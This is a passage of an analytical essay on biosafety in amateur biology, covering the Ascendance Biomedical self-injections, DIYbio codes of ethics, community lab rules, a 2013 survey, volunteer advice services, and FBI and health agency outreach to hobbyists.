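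The herpes self-injection followed on 4 February 2018, at a body-hacking conference in Austin, Texas. Contemporary reports by Fischer and Alvarez (2018), MIT Technology Review's *A biotech CEO explains why he injected himself with a DIY herpes* (2018) and Gizmodo all identify the man as Aaron Traywick, the 28-year-old chief executive of Ascendance Biomedical. He is easily confused with others because several people were testing the company's products. Andreas Stuermer, the Austrian biohacker who thought of the herpes treatment, had planned to inject himself but backed out. Tristan Roberts had injected himself with a different Ascendance product, a supposed HIV therapy, in October 2017.

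Traywick had little scientific training, and the people who made the injection contradicted the description of it that he gave Gizmodo after the event. When an audience member asked whether an ethics committee had reviewed the experiment, he answered "No", and the crowd laughed, according to Gizmodo.

Other biohackers quickly disowned him. Zayner wrote that Ascendance was "making the biohacker community look like idiot scammers" and apologised for his own public injection, which he feared had made such experiments look like whims. In *A Biohacker Regrets Publicly Injecting Himself With CRISPR*, he predicted that somebody would get hurt eventually. He seems to have regretted the spectacle more than the self-experiment, since two years later he was making his own covid vaccine.

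Traywick's colleagues went further. A week after the injection, Roberts announced on a livestream that he was leaving until the company removed Traywick, its chief executive, whom he called a scam artist. The transcript, diyhpl.us' *Ascendance Biomedical update w/ Tristan Roberts et al* (2018), includes his account of how the team tried to keep Traywick out of their laboratory in Jacksonville, Florida. Roberts said Traywick pushed someone, took the key and had the landlord change the locks, which shut the team out and left perhaps $50,000 worth of equipment inside, much of it not Traywick's. The Scientist's *Biohacker Injects DIY Herpes Vaccine on Facebook Live* adds that Stuermer and several others also left.

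Their complaints overlapped with the values in the codes. According to Roberts, Traywick had promised open-source methods and then talked of "open-source trade secrets". He advertised a "cure" without the evidence to support it, and he dismissed his researchers' warning that a treatment based on a single antibody could breed resistant HIV. Yet nobody in the transcript mentions a code of ethics, and much of the anger was about money and control. The team had norms and acted on them, but only after months of working with Traywick and two injections on camera. Traywick died that April, as Yeager reported in *Biohacker Aaron Traywick Found Dead in DC Float Spa*, so nobody can tell whether losing his scientists would have stopped him.

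### Would amateurs have been careful anyway?

The best evidence that a code changed conduct would be records of how amateurs worked before and after 2011, or a comparison of similar labs with and without a code. There are no such records from before the codes, because the Wilson Center's 2013 survey was the community's first. Without either kind of evidence, researchers could look for people who altered or dropped an experiment and gave the code as their reason.

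There is better evidence that groups knew of the codes. Erikainen examined the websites of 88 DIYbio initiatives in late 2019 and found that many listed or linked to the codes. She cautions that a group's leaders often write its website, and that websites cannot show what members do in the lab.

Wexler and colleagues came closest to testing behaviour when they interviewed 12 people running or working on JOGL projects. Nine knew of the platform's biosafety guidelines, but none mentioned using them. Eight of those nine had received a small JOGL grant, and grant applicants had to tick a box stating that they had read the guidelines and would follow them. The three who did not know of the guidelines had received no grant. The sample is so small that this is only suggestive, but requiring applicants to tick the box seems to have been a good way to get them to notice the guidelines.

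There are innocent reasons why nobody reported using the guidelines. Some projects involved only software or teaching, and most of the others never got far enough for biosafety to matter. The few projects that did tended to have experienced biologists in charge. "Most of the people who would need them sort of knew it already," one board member said. The JOGL guidelines were fifteen pages long and gave specific advice on matters such as collecting samples. If they had no visible effect on how people worked, the DIYbio codes' instruction to "Adopt safe practices" probably had little effect either.

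The meetings where the codes were written may have mattered more than the codes themselves. JOGL's chief executive proposed a biosafety board on 11 March 2020, and by early April its ten members had published their guidelines. Members said they could work quickly because most of them already knew and trusted one another, had contacts among professional biosafety officers and could draw on a draft of the handbook. Some traced this work back to the codes of 2011. But many other meetings and grants came in between, so the congresses were only partly responsible.

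The Royal Society of Biology, a British professional body, cites the codes in arguing that alarmed commentators overlook a culture of responsibility among amateurs. But the codes could just as well be a result of that culture as a cause of it, since people who give up a day to discuss ethics are probably careful already.

A rival explanation for the lack of disasters is that amateurs were cautious from the start and capable of little harm. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that the members who do sophisticated work tend to be trained biologists. Complete amateurs struggle even with simple experiments, because much laboratory skill is tacit and has to be learned through practice, not from written instructions. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 76% of respondents had or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. Such people would have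 learned safe habits at university or at work. Mehlman and colleagues add that handling dangerous infectious agents takes more sophistication than most home laboratories have.

This explanation fits the evidence better than the codes do, but it has weaknesses. Mehlman and colleagues found no reports of dangerous lapses in community labs, although a lab that had one would have had little reason to publicise it. Not everyone was cautious, either. The notes from July 2011 mention an FBI case involving someone who worked in an apartment with lentiviruses, which can insert genes into human cells.

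If training and limited ability explain most of the good record, a code should matter most for people who lack training and caution. Traywick lacked both, and the codes did not stop him.

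## Did community labs and expert advice make amateur biology safer?

Community labs probably made amateur biology safer, although nobody has measured by how much. The people who run a lab can refuse people, projects or materials, which nobody could do with a code of ethics alone. Online advice from experts could also reach people working at home, but there is little sign that it changed what they did. Both the labs and the advice services ran on volunteers and small grants, and several have closed or become inactive.

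### From proposal to waste bin

Suppose a new member of BioCurious, the community lab in Silicon Valley, wants to make harmless *E. coli* glow. Even if the project is only for fun, she must register it with the lab's safety board and wait for a review. Under the lab's code of conduct, which Mehlman and colleagues reproduce, she must also tell the lab in advance about every reagent (any chemical or biological ingredient) she plans to bring in. If she were under 18, she would also need a supervising adult, and both would have to pass an online safety test.

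The reviewers mainly need to know whether the work fits within biosafety level 1, as hers does. This limit is probably the most important safeguard, because it still works when members are careless. If she spills her culture or forgets to wash her hands, the bacteria are unlikely to make anyone ill.

*Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reports that the directors of Genspace in New York assess each new member and project for safety. When they lack the expertise to judge a proposal, they ask an advisory committee of university professors and professional biosafety officers. *The Scientist* reports that Genspace recruited outside advisers in December 2011, and that these advisers also check that members follow the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). The guidelines are compulsory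 only for research that is federally funded or takes place at an institution that receives federal funding, so most community labs that follow them do so voluntarily.

Even a safe plan can go wrong if the person carrying it out is inexperienced. Before a project starts at SoundBio, a community lab in Washington State, staff certify that the member can use the relevant materials. At BioCurious, a new member would wear gloves, a lab coat and goggles, and clean her work surface before and after each session. Other people would usually be in the room. Grushkin and colleagues expected them to notice suspicious behaviour, but their presence is probably more useful for catching ordinary mistakes, such as a beginner reaching for the wrong bottle.

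The new member's last task is to dispose of her glowing bacteria. BUGSS (2025), a community lab in Baltimore, tells members in its safety manual to plan for disposal before they begin any experiment. In 2013, according to Grushkin and colleagues, all community labs had contracts with biological waste companies, and many amateurs killed their bacteria and yeast with bleach first. The new member cannot take her bacteria home, because BioCurious requires genetically modified material to stay in the lab where it was developed.

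Grushkin and colleagues concede that a determined person could get around these rules by deceiving the other members. They add that anyone who smuggled in a dangerous pathogen would be the person most at risk, since the lab lacks the equipment to handle it safely. Others working nearby would also be at risk. A lab can also choose a higher limit, as Counter Culture Labs in California did when it allowed work at biosafety level 2.

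A rule about keeping material indoors also does not help when a project aims to send it out. In 2013 a group in California raised almost $500,000 from the public to develop a glowing plant, and offered seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The group included two scientists with doctorates, so the plan did not result from a lack of training.

### What the 2013 survey found

The best figures on how many amateurs worked in labs like these come from the survey that Grushkin and colleagues ran for the Wilson Center between January and March 2013. Grushkin, a co-founder of Genspace, designed the 26 questions with input from Todd Kuiken of the Wilson Center and Jason Bobe of DIYbio.org. All three knew the community well but also had an interest in showing that it was safe.

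They received 359 replies, 82% of them from the United States. Respondents could skip questions, so the percentages below have different bases.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Places of work (several answers allowed) | 46% in a community lab, 35% in a hackerspace, 28% in an academic, corporate or government lab, 26% at home |
| Worked only at home | 23 people, or 8% |
| Added a gene to bacteria in the past two years | About 45% |
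| Synthesised a gene in the past two years | 13% |
| Used BSL-2 organisms in the past two years | 12 of 210, or 6% |
| Took waste to a university lab | 8 of 212, or 4% |
| Attitude to sharing their work | 73% favoured openness, 6% preferred privacy |
| More government oversight now | 75% against |
| More government oversight in future | 57% against |

Grushkin and colleagues concluded that 92% of amateurs worked in group spaces, but they counted university, company and government labs as group spaces. They reported that only one person worked exclusively in these institutional labs, but their totals add up only if the number was 32, so a fair number of the "amateurs" apparently did all their experiments at an institution.

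Most of the 12 people who had used BSL-2 organisms worked with human cell lines, which do not cause disease themselves but can carry human viruses. Others used mice, one reported working with pit vipers, and another was developing a way to detect influenza. The survey did not establish what these people had done or where, and some may have worked in a university lab with proper supervision. Grushkin and colleagues put the whole community at 3,000 to 4,000 people. If the 210 who answered the question were typical, roughly 170 to 230 people in the community had used BSL-2 organisms.

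Some of the hobbyists who responded accepted the idea of future oversight. Some of these thought amateurs should follow the same rules as academic and industrial labs, others preferred to regulate organisms and equipment instead of people, and a third group said it should depend on the technology. One respondent would want new rules once people could synthesise the poliovirus genome at home.

The survey could not reach people outside the community. Grushkin and colleagues recruited through the DIYbio.org message board, the online forums of hackerspaces and community labs, and the leaders of local groups. They estimated the community's size from DIYbio.org's subscribers and the labs' own figures. Both the sample and the estimate would therefore miss anyone who worked alone and never joined a group or forum. The survey found that 8% of respondents worked only at home, but that figure would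 have been the same if another 1,000 people had been experimenting at home without telling anyone.

People who had done something risky also had a reason not to answer. Of the 359 respondents, 149 did not answer the question about BSL-2 organisms, though many of them may have grown tired of the questionnaire. The survey can show that many amateurs had supervision, but not that supervision made them safer, because it did not compare accidents in community labs with accidents at home.

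### Advice for people working alone

DIYbio.org started Ask a Biosafety Expert in January 2013 with money from the Wilson Center and the Sloan Foundation. It was the closest thing to a safety committee for people with home labs. According to its instructions, *How It Works*, amateurs sent in questions online, anonymously if they wished. A committee of volunteer biosafety professionals chose which to answer, and several of them drafted each reply together. The service then published the reply so others with the same problem could read it.

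Bobe (2013) told the mailing list that the service had taken more than a year to set up and would start with three experts answering questions. He did not know how many questions to expect. By the following February there were 14 volunteers. When a member said he had seen no new answers for a couple of months, Bobe (2014) replied that the volunteers had answered six questions in the past few weeks. At that pace the service could help someone plan a home lab, but it was too slow to help in an emergency such as a spill.

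Mehlman and colleagues attribute the service's later closure to the cost of liability insurance, which would have protected the service if someone followed its advice and got hurt. Bobe's closure notice, *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, does not mention insurance. He writes instead that the experts often knew little about the questioner's workspace, that "context matters a lot", and that he would like to hear from anyone willing to fund a biosafety programme.

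The explanations are compatible. Insurance is one of the costs a funder could have covered, and advisers have more reason to worry about lawsuits if they can't see the workspace they are advising on. DIYbio.org had already published a disclaimer saying that its answers were educational and came without any guarantee, but if Mehlman and colleagues are right, the disclaimer was not enough to ease advisers' worries about lawsuits.

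The closure mattered most to people without a lab. Genspace members could still ask the lab's directors, but Mehlman and colleagues found that independent experimenters could take questions only to the online platform JOGL. They propose a volunteer board to review amateurs' plans, with insurance for the reviewers. The board could also arrange insurance for people who submit their projects, as the National Association of Rocketry does for its members. That would give hobbyists working alone a practical reason to ask for advice.

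### The pandemic test

The covid pandemic gave volunteer experts a much larger group to advise. The most detailed study of how amateur biologists deal with safety looked at JOGL's biosafety board. Project members knew about the board's guidelines but did not report using them. Wexler and colleagues searched JOGL's public chat channels from March to August 2020 for discussions of biosafety, and analysed about 1,300 pages of material. In the first half of 2021 they interviewed 31 people, 13 of whom had worked on the guidelines or joined the safety discussions.

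One interviewee recalled that early in the pandemic, people proposed collecting samples with swabs, which could have brought the virus into community labs that were not equipped for it. Others quickly objected: "Hold on. Let's think that through." This is the study's best example of advice preventing a dangerous experiment. The advice came from other participants in an ordinary conversation, not from a formal review, and it depended on the proposers telling everyone their plans.

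JOGL's chief executive, Thomas Landrain, wanted the board to review projects as well as write guidelines and answer questions. Most board members preferred only to advise. They worried about authority and liability, and they had no procedure for approving a project, dealing with violations or hearing an appeal. Some also feared that compulsory review would drive people away. One board member, who had a career in biosafety, recalled flatly refusing a researcher only "maybe four or five times", because there is nearly always a safe way to do the work.

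That approach suits a university, where the biosafety officer can walk into the lab and the researcher has to listen, but JOGL's board could not see anyone's lab work. Its members also lost energy within months. Some of JOGL's leaders complained that the members had treated their job as finished once the guidelines were out, even though somebody still had to make sure people read them. A board member answered that the board had neither the time nor the money to train people and check on them.

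### What wore the labs down

Community labs lasted longer than the advice services, but they exhausted their organisers. Eireiner interviewed 23 amateur biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between May 2020 and September 2022. The British organisers agreed that money was their greatest problem. Rising rents forced some labs to move, and the pandemic reduced their membership, which had provided both fees and volunteers. By 2022 only two community labs in Britain, in London and Cambridge, had the official notification they needed for genetic modification. BricoBio, in Montreal, closed its space the same year.

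German groups coped better, partly because they did a lot online and met in parks and pubs. This saved rent, but it also left members without a shared bench where someone more experienced could watch them work.

Most organisers had day jobs. In their free time they dealt with paperwork, repairs, supplies, events and volunteers, and the safety rules depended on the same few people. Some let start-ups use the lab because companies paid higher fees. One British organiser ended up spending free time as an unpaid assistant to these start-ups, which seldom helped to train other members.

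Community labs everywhere were short of trainers. At a university, a beginner learns by working alongside somebody experienced, often for months. A community lab may have a dozen beginners and one qualified volunteer, who is available one evening a week. Amino Labs, a Canadian company that sells genetic engineering kits, offers them as a solution, with the slogan "let the kits be your mentors!" A kit can include good instructions, but it can't correct a beginner's mistakes.

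Some groups shut down without announcing it. British organisers call them "zombie spaces" because they still look active online but don't reply to messages. Eireiner found dozens of unanswered posts from newcomers asking about meetings, projects or safety inductions, and British regulators had also written to groups without getting a reply. A newcomer who hears nothing may give up, or may try the experiment at home. Officials may also rely on a local lab to monitor the area's amateurs without knowing that it has closed.

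Eireiner found her interviewees at events, in labs and through referrals, and she warns that people working alone are probably under-represented. She also interviewed them during the pandemic, an unusually bad time for organisations that need people to meet in person. But community labs had financial problems before then. In 2013 membership of an American lab cost about $85 to $100 a month, so a lab with nine members would have collected at most $900 a month towards rent, supplies and waste disposal. Grushkin and colleagues urged governments to help pay for networks of community labs. They cited Paris, which gave a lab called La Paillasse public funding and 900 square feet of free space.

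### The reported death of DIYbio.org

Mehlman and colleagues wrote that DIYbio.org "essentially ceased operations in 2018", yet it has a working website, a directory of labs and a monthly newsletter. Both can be true because the organisation, which had once run congresses and an advice service, turned mainly to maintaining a directory. In March 2018, *Announcing DIYbiosphere* (Bobe, 2018) introduced an open directory that groups could edit themselves, because the organisation could not keep its old list of local groups up to date. According to *About DIYbio.org*, the new directory then became its main programme.

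The newsletter's first edition, *DIYbio Monthly, Issue #1* (2026), came out in August and acknowledged that the organisation's community news had been "dormant for a long time". It also reports that the editors corrected old addresses in the directory and merged duplicate entries. An AI helps compile the newsletter, and a person reviews it before it goes out. Someone who visited the website in 2022 could reasonably have thought the organisation dead, but it has since had a modest revival. Its biosafety advice service, Ask a Biosafety Expert, is still closed.

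The original mailing list, where members discussed safety for about a decade, has also become much quieter. In May 2026 one member asked what had killed the movement. Randall (2026), who co-founded a community lab in Durham, North Carolina, replied that it had not died but "just went local". His lab had eight or nine active members, two recent grants and little contact with other groups. He suspected that some of his members had never heard of the mailing list.

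If Randall is right, the loss of the central organisation may have done little harm to everyday safety, which depends on the people in each lab. But the loss makes it harder for labs to learn from one another. A lab that discovers a problem with a popular experiment has fewer ways to warn others trying it.

### How much the clean record proves

Mehlman and colleagues concluded from the lack of reported lapses that community labs were supervising their members well enough. Sundaram, in *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories*, argues that discussions about regulating amateurs tend to ignore how much oversight the labs already provide. The safety record is better than the alarming headlines of the early 2010s suggested.

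The evidence on safety would be stronger if anyone had been collecting incident reports. The *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook* advises labs to keep a written record when they discipline a member, but it does not tell people whether to report a rogue experiment to the authorities. Mehlman and colleagues note that someone who merely knows about a harmful experiment and stays silent is unlikely to be prosecuted or sued. They recommend that the community adopt an ethical duty to report.

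The number of labs is also small. Grushkin and colleagues counted at least 14 in Europe and North America in 2013. If 14 labs each operated for ten years, reported every accident, and had a 1% chance of a serious one each year, the chance of seeing no serious accidents would be 0.99^140, or about one in four. A clean record over that period could therefore rule out frequent serious accidents but not occasional ones.

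The labs mostly handled organisms that can't do much damage, so their procedures could have failed often without making anyone ill. One Canadian organiser told Eireiner that community labs are too small for the serious mistakes and crimes that happen at universities. Others pointed out that people who want to do advanced work usually have to move to an institution.

However, low capability and the labs' precautions are not entirely separate explanations, because the labs kept capability low on purpose. Counter Culture Labs showed that a community lab could go beyond biosafety level 1, so the others gave up some capability by staying at that level. I do not credit the committees with preventing epidemics, but a rule that limited thousands of beginners to harmless organisms probably prevented some infections.

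A better test would be a record of which projects safety committees refused or changed, and of the spills and near misses in the projects they approved. No community lab appears to have published such a record.

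## What did cooperation with the FBI and health agencies achieve?

In May 2004 the artist Steven Kurtz called emergency services from his home in Buffalo, New York, after waking to find that his wife had died in her sleep. The police noticed a home laboratory and dishes of bacteria and alerted the FBI. Kurtz belonged to Critical Art Ensemble, a collective that makes art about science and politics, and the bacteria were for its projects. According to *The Worry of Biohacking* (Zimmer, 2009), all he had was a PCR machine and "some harmless soil bacteria".

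FBI agents suspected Kurtz of bioterrorism, but a grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud, over how he had obtained his bacteria. A judge dismissed the case in 2008, after Kurtz had spent nearly four years facing a possible prison sentence. Accounts of the case often get the charge wrong. For example, *Steve Kurtz interview* (Bishop, 2010), a post to the DIYbio mailing list, forwards an interview whose introduction says the FBI arrested him for bioterrorism.

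Amateur biologists could imagine the same thing happening to them. In a 2010 talk transcribed on diyhpl.us, the computer security researcher Len Sassaman warned that a nosy neighbour's report could bring men in biohazard suits through the windows. He wanted amateurs to explain themselves to police and legislators before that happened. The case also hurt the FBI. Its work in this area depends mainly on tips, according to the July 2011 meeting notes on diyhpl.us, and scientists who fear the FBI don't send any. One reader wrote to The Scientist that researchers would be right to hold back until the FBI changed the procedures that had led to the Kurtz case, and that "PR and marketing" would not be enough.

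From 2009 the FBI tried to win over amateur biologists instead. The good relations it built with several American labs probably prevented some frightening misunderstandings. It is much harder to establish whether they prevented any crime, and the officials in charge had no example to give when asked.

### An agent to call

The FBI set up its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006, in response to the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The directorate relies on coordinators, special agents trained in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has at least one. The coordinators get to know local police, hospitals, universities and companies, so that everyone knows whom to call in an emergency.

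Edward You, a supervisory special agent at FBI headquarters, extended this system to amateurs. He had worked in gene therapy and cancer research before joining the bureau, and he told the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy, that it helped to "speak their language". He would meet a group, discuss security with its members, and introduce them to their local coordinator, who kept up the relationship. Genspace in New York was one of the first labs to get a visit.

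Sean Donahue, the coordinator for the San Francisco area, explained the arrangement to amateurs in a 2012 talk, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Security issues session*. If a thief broke into BioCurious and the lab reported it, he said, local police who had never heard of the place might panic at what they found inside, and the lab could end up like Kurtz. If its members called Donahue, he could tell the police who they were. He could also introduce them to local public health officials. He stressed that he was not a regulator, did not check anyone's safety precautions and did not turn up unannounced.

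The FBI reached students through the iGEM competition. It became a sponsor in 2009, and *Synthetic Biology and National Security* (So, 2013), a set of slides from the directorate, lists it at the "Gold" tier. Agents taught competitors about past biological attacks and asked them to watch for suspicious activity. FBI officials later said that their contact with amateurs had grown out of iGEM because so many people were both amateurs and iGEM participants.

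The FBI also ran conferences. *FBI, AAAS Collaborate on Ambitious Outreach to Biotech Researchers and DIY Biologists* (Lempinen, 2011) describes how a partnership with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) helped bring agents and biologists together. The FBI sent amateurs polite letters inviting them to workshops, along with plane tickets. The largest workshop was in June 2012 in Walnut Creek, near San Francisco, and guests came from as far away as Finland and Indonesia. According to an article preserved by News Sniffer, members of a community space in Manchester wondered what the FBI could learn from them, since they had been breeding snails and using DNA to check the tuna in their sushi.

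Mehlman and colleagues call these conferences annual, but there seem to have been only a few. An FBI official described Walnut Creek as the third. In *diybio article in the economist*, McCorkle (September 2014) quoted a magazine's claim that the FBI held one every year and asked whether the agency had stopped inviting him. Cory Tobin of the Los Angeles group replied that he knew of only two. The official and Tobin may have been counting different things, since some early meetings also included professional scientists, but McCorkle and Tobin were regular guests and would probably have heard of a yearly event.

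### What the labs and the FBI gained

The labs benefited mainly from having someone to vouch for them. The FBI helped Genspace deal with the fire and health authorities, which matter more to a new lab from day to day than counter-terrorism does. The notes from the July 2011 meeting advise amateurs to let the coordinator introduce them to the local police rather than walk into the station and announce that they have a laboratory.

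That joke had a serious point, because officials have to respond to anything that might be a weapon. Craig Fair, who oversaw counter-terrorism at the FBI's San Francisco office, told the guests at Walnut Creek that someone had caused an alarm at that week's US Open golf tournament by sprinkling white powder on a green. The powder turned out to be the ashes of somebody's father, according to the transcript on diyhpl.us. When an alarm involves a lab, a coordinator who already knows the lab can rule out a weapon much sooner.

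Agents learned from amateurs as well. Mac Cowell of DIYbio attended a training event for about 200 agents in 2010. Edward You said amateurs told the FBI where biotechnology was heading, which helped it prepare for future threats. Cooperation also helped the FBI politically. Donahue said part of the pressure to deal with amateurs came from members of Congress and others who were angry that nobody regulated them. The FBI could now answer that it was talking to the amateurs and that they were doing good work. This also protected the labs, because the likely alternative was regulation.

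Edward You of the FBI told the Combating Terrorism Center that "through our engagements" the amateurs had developed a sense of civic responsibility and gone on to write their codes of ethics. The FBI may have encouraged the codes, since its first meetings with amateurs came before them. But the organisers also had other backers and their own reasons for writing codes, including bad press.

Perhaps the FBI helped amateur biologists most by giving them a place to meet. They had no professional association or employer to pay for their travel, and Joseph Jackson of BioCurious believed the Walnut Creek meeting was the first time the international groups had all met face to face. Mehlman and colleagues record a joke that DIYbio would not be where it was without the FBI's support.

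### Three days in Walnut Creek

Michael Scroggins, a researcher studying DIYbio, attended the 2012 workshop and describes it in *DIYbio and the “New FBI”*. He writes that the agents tried hard to distance themselves from the past, repeatedly saying they belonged to a "new FBI" that gathered intelligence and wanted to get to know people instead of breaking down doors as the old one had. Some agents stood up to testify to the change in a way that reminded him of an evangelical church.

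The agents placed the turning point in the months before 11 September 2001, when the hijackers were taking flying lessons in the United States. They said the new FBI would have heard about those students from their instructors. Nobody explicitly compared community labs to flight schools, but the guests could infer that the FBI wanted similar tips from them.

*Becoming biohackers* (Charisius, Friebe and Karberg, 2013) describes an FBI session about an invented lab member called Deb, who sneaks in castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, and gets into aggressive political arguments. The agent leading the session asked whether the others should report her, and the FBI's answer was yes. On the next slide, Deb had left the lab to work at home, where the police arrested her for experimenting with human pathogens and toxins. The newspapers in the story called her a biohacker, which was the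 worst part for Charisius, Friebe and Karberg, three German journalists who had been experimenting with DNA themselves.

The scenario is too easy, because castor beans and political rage together would worry anyone. A real lab is more likely to see one odd sign with several innocent explanations. A guest asked Donahue whether labs should call the FBI whenever someone suspicious walked in. He admitted that there was no definitive line, but told them to use their own judgement first and to call if they could not settle the matter among themselves or if the person was working with a "select agent", a dangerous pathogen or toxin that American law controls.

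Outside the sessions, the guests swapped advice about landlords, insurance and how to vet new members. They also discussed how to work with the FBI or around it. Guests could want the free trip without trusting the people who paid for it, so we can't tell from the FBI's guest list how many amateurs would have called a coordinator with concerns about a friend.

### The objections

Rüdiger Trojok, a biohacker from Freiburg, told Charisius and colleagues that asking amateurs to report one another reminded him of the Stasi, the East German secret police. "Biohacking is not the FBI's, it's a civilian business," he said. But he favoured rules, and with Lisa Thalheim of Berlin he had drafted a scheme in which amateurs would register, suspend certain kinds of experiment and inspect one another's labs voluntarily. When they presented it at the London School of Economics in 2011, some of the audience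 found it too restrictive. Jason Bobe preferred general principles such as "do no harm", along with expert advice for anyone who wanted it. Trojok was one of the FBI's sharpest critics, yet he wanted closer supervision than Bobe did, provided that it came from other amateurs.

An FBI spokeswoman said the bureau was not watching or investigating any biohacker labs, had never had to close one, and saw "absolutely nothing criminal" in what amateurs did. But Mehlman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the directorate "continues to monitor" amateur biology, and that the FBI has sent observers to meetings, labs and the hacker convention DefCon since 2009. Bobe joked in 2010 that 30% of the people on the DIYbio mailing list were spammers and the other 70% were law enforcement officials. The spokeswoman's account and Mehlman's may both be accurate, because an agent who comes openly to a lab's events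 can learn a great deal about its members without opening an investigation.

Critics also feared that people would stop talking about their work if they expected officials to be listening. This would have harmed safety, since amateurs used the mailing list to ask one another for advice. There is some evidence of mistrust among professionals. In an earlier survey, described in a *Science* article that Bishop (2010) copied to another mailing list, only a third of researchers were comfortable sharing their research with agents, and 14% were comfortable with the FBI helping to monitor research. The survey does not show how amateurs felt or whether the friendly approach changed anyone's mind. Ellen Jorgensen, the president of Genspace, said in the same article that cooperation did not come easily to many amateurs but that the meetings had built some trust.

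The FBI's advice could also conflict with the movement's principles. At the July 2011 meeting, amateurs heard that requests from foreign countries for extra details about their methods were suspicious. The note-taker added, "what about open access?" The North American code of ethics, drafted that month, put open access first.

I find the objection about safety more convincing than the comparison with the Stasi. A police agency looks for people who mean harm, but most of the danger in a beginners' lab comes from accidents. Nathan McCorkle distinguished preventing accidents from the FBI's concern with "nefarious purpose" at Walnut Creek, and Donahue, by his own description, did not check safety precautions. Todd Kuiken of the Wilson Center suggested that a lab with doubts about an experiment should first consult the planned Ask a Biosafety Expert service, and go to the FBI if the experts said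 nobody should be doing it. That order was sensible, but the service has closed, while the FBI still has its coordinators.

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a 2014 study of the debate about misuse of synthetic biology, criticises the focus on amateurs. It observes that discussions of risk kept shifting to outsiders, with biohackers as the standard example, and treated everyone inside official laboratories as harmless. The FBI, however, had concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

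A guest at Walnut Creek raised the same point after a talk by Jackson, asking why the FBI concentrated on amateurs when the United States had only hundreds of active ones and produced tens of thousands of biology PhDs. Nathaniel Head, the supervisory special agent who organised the workshop, replied that the FBI had also visited about 20 universities, but had met "a huge wall" of academics who did not want it in the room. Amateurs got invitations partly because they were willing to come. *Biosecurity and the Select Agent Program* (So, 2011), a set of slides, supports Head's statement that the FBI also visited universities. It lists six dated visits to universities and research institutes between September 2010 and May 2011, and DIYbio is a small item in the programme.

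### Health and safety agencies

A health agency can get to know amateurs without asking them to watch for terrorists. The Public Health Agency of Canada hosted summits for the country's amateur biologists in 2016 and 2020. Eireiner interviewed eight Canadians, among others, and found that many of them valued the summits as a chance to meet like-minded people, and that some had formed lasting connections there. Newcomers relied heavily on advice from experienced organisers, and a national meeting made them easier to find.

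Canadians spoke freely about experimenting at home, whereas some British and German amateurs avoided the subject. Such openness helps regulators, who can't advise a lab they don't know exists. The summits don't fully explain it, however. One Canadian had a working garage lab by 2010, six years before the first summit, and Eireiner also links the openness to permissive rules and the popular image of entrepreneurs starting out in garages. A summit every four years was also not enough to keep the labs going. The Toronto group has apparently gone dormant, and the Ottawa group, which used to set up its equipment in a public library, moved online when the library closed during the pandemic.

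Britain's Health and Safety Executive did less. It provided a contact point and mostly left amateurs to get in touch. This takes few resources and doesn't make anyone feel watched, but it relies on amateurs to make the effort, and some groups that regulators wrote to never replied.

In Germany, state agencies oversee laboratories and are used to dealing with universities and companies. Federal officials had evaluated the amateur movement extensively, but amateurs still had trouble finding anyone to ask about complying with the country's permit rules.

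The Dutch had similar trouble. At Walnut Creek, one participant hoped the American model would spread so that Dutch amateurs wouldn't have to commit a crime to get some attention. The easiest feature of the FBI programme for others to copy is a named contact, who does not have to be a police officer. A biosafety official would be more useful for most questions in a community lab.

### Looking for a result

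At Walnut Creek, Cowell asked what metrics the FBI could show foreign agencies if it wanted them to adopt its approach. "Well, I don't know," Head began, and then explained why law enforcement likes to know what is out there. The FBI handed out evaluation forms, but these asked guests what they had found valuable about the conference.

Reports of an actual threat are just as scarce. When someone at the workshop asked whether a real Deb had ever existed, Head said no. About five years later, the Combating Terrorism Center asked You whether amateur labs had produced any leads. He answered, "There have been no identified threats", and spoke instead about what amateurs had taught the FBI.

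A few incidents come closer. The prosecutor declined to take up the case of the lentiviruses in an apartment, which You mentioned at the July 2011 meeting, and the notes do not record whether an amateur had reported it. Genspace once turned away an applicant whose proposed research did not fit the lab. Donahue cited this as an example of good vetting but added that the man had done nothing bad. Megan Palmer, a biosecurity researcher at Stanford, told VICE that iGEM students had worked with the FBI to help biotechnology companies find weaknesses that a bioterrorist could exploit. That is a concrete benefit, but it came from students in an organised competition, not from hobbyists informing on each other.

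One reason for the lack of reports may be that reporting is hard. The FBI has a similar arrangement with companies that make DNA to order. So's 2013 slides show that a company that flags an order can pass it to the local coordinator for assessment. The company has a particular sequence and a named customer to report, whereas a community lab may have only a bad feeling about someone. Yet even companies find it difficult to report their customers, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). The industry group that first worked out a reporting procedure with the FBI relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

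The most impressive-sounding evidence for the programme, that no amateur biologist is known to have carried out an attack, proves very little. Suppose that without outreach, amateurs would commit a serious biological attack in the United States about once in 50 years, a 2% chance each year. The chance of no attack in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 would then be 0.98^17, or 71%. If outreach halved the yearly risk, the chance would be 0.99^17, or 84%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that outreach halved the risk or did nothing should, after 17 years without a known attack, put the chance that it worked at 54%. Even if the alternative to outreach doing nothing were that it stopped every attack, that chance would rise to only 59%. The 50-year figure is a guess, but if attacks are rarer than that, the lack of attacks is even weaker evidence.

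Attacks of this kind seem to be rare. VICE's article mentions two in the United States, the anthrax letters and the 1984 poisoning of ten Oregon salad bars by cult members, which sickened more than 750 people. Neither involved a hobbyist or genetic engineering. Eckard Wimmer, the virologist who first showed that scientists could rebuild the poliovirus from pieces of genetic material, told Charisius and colleagues that "nature is the better bioterrorist", because extracting a poison from a plant is far easier than designing a germ. Someone who wanted to kill people would have little reason to join a community lab.

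The problem extends beyond amateurs. Mauroni (2026) argues in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* that the United States may be better prepared for bioterrorism than it was in 2001, but that it is unclear by how much.

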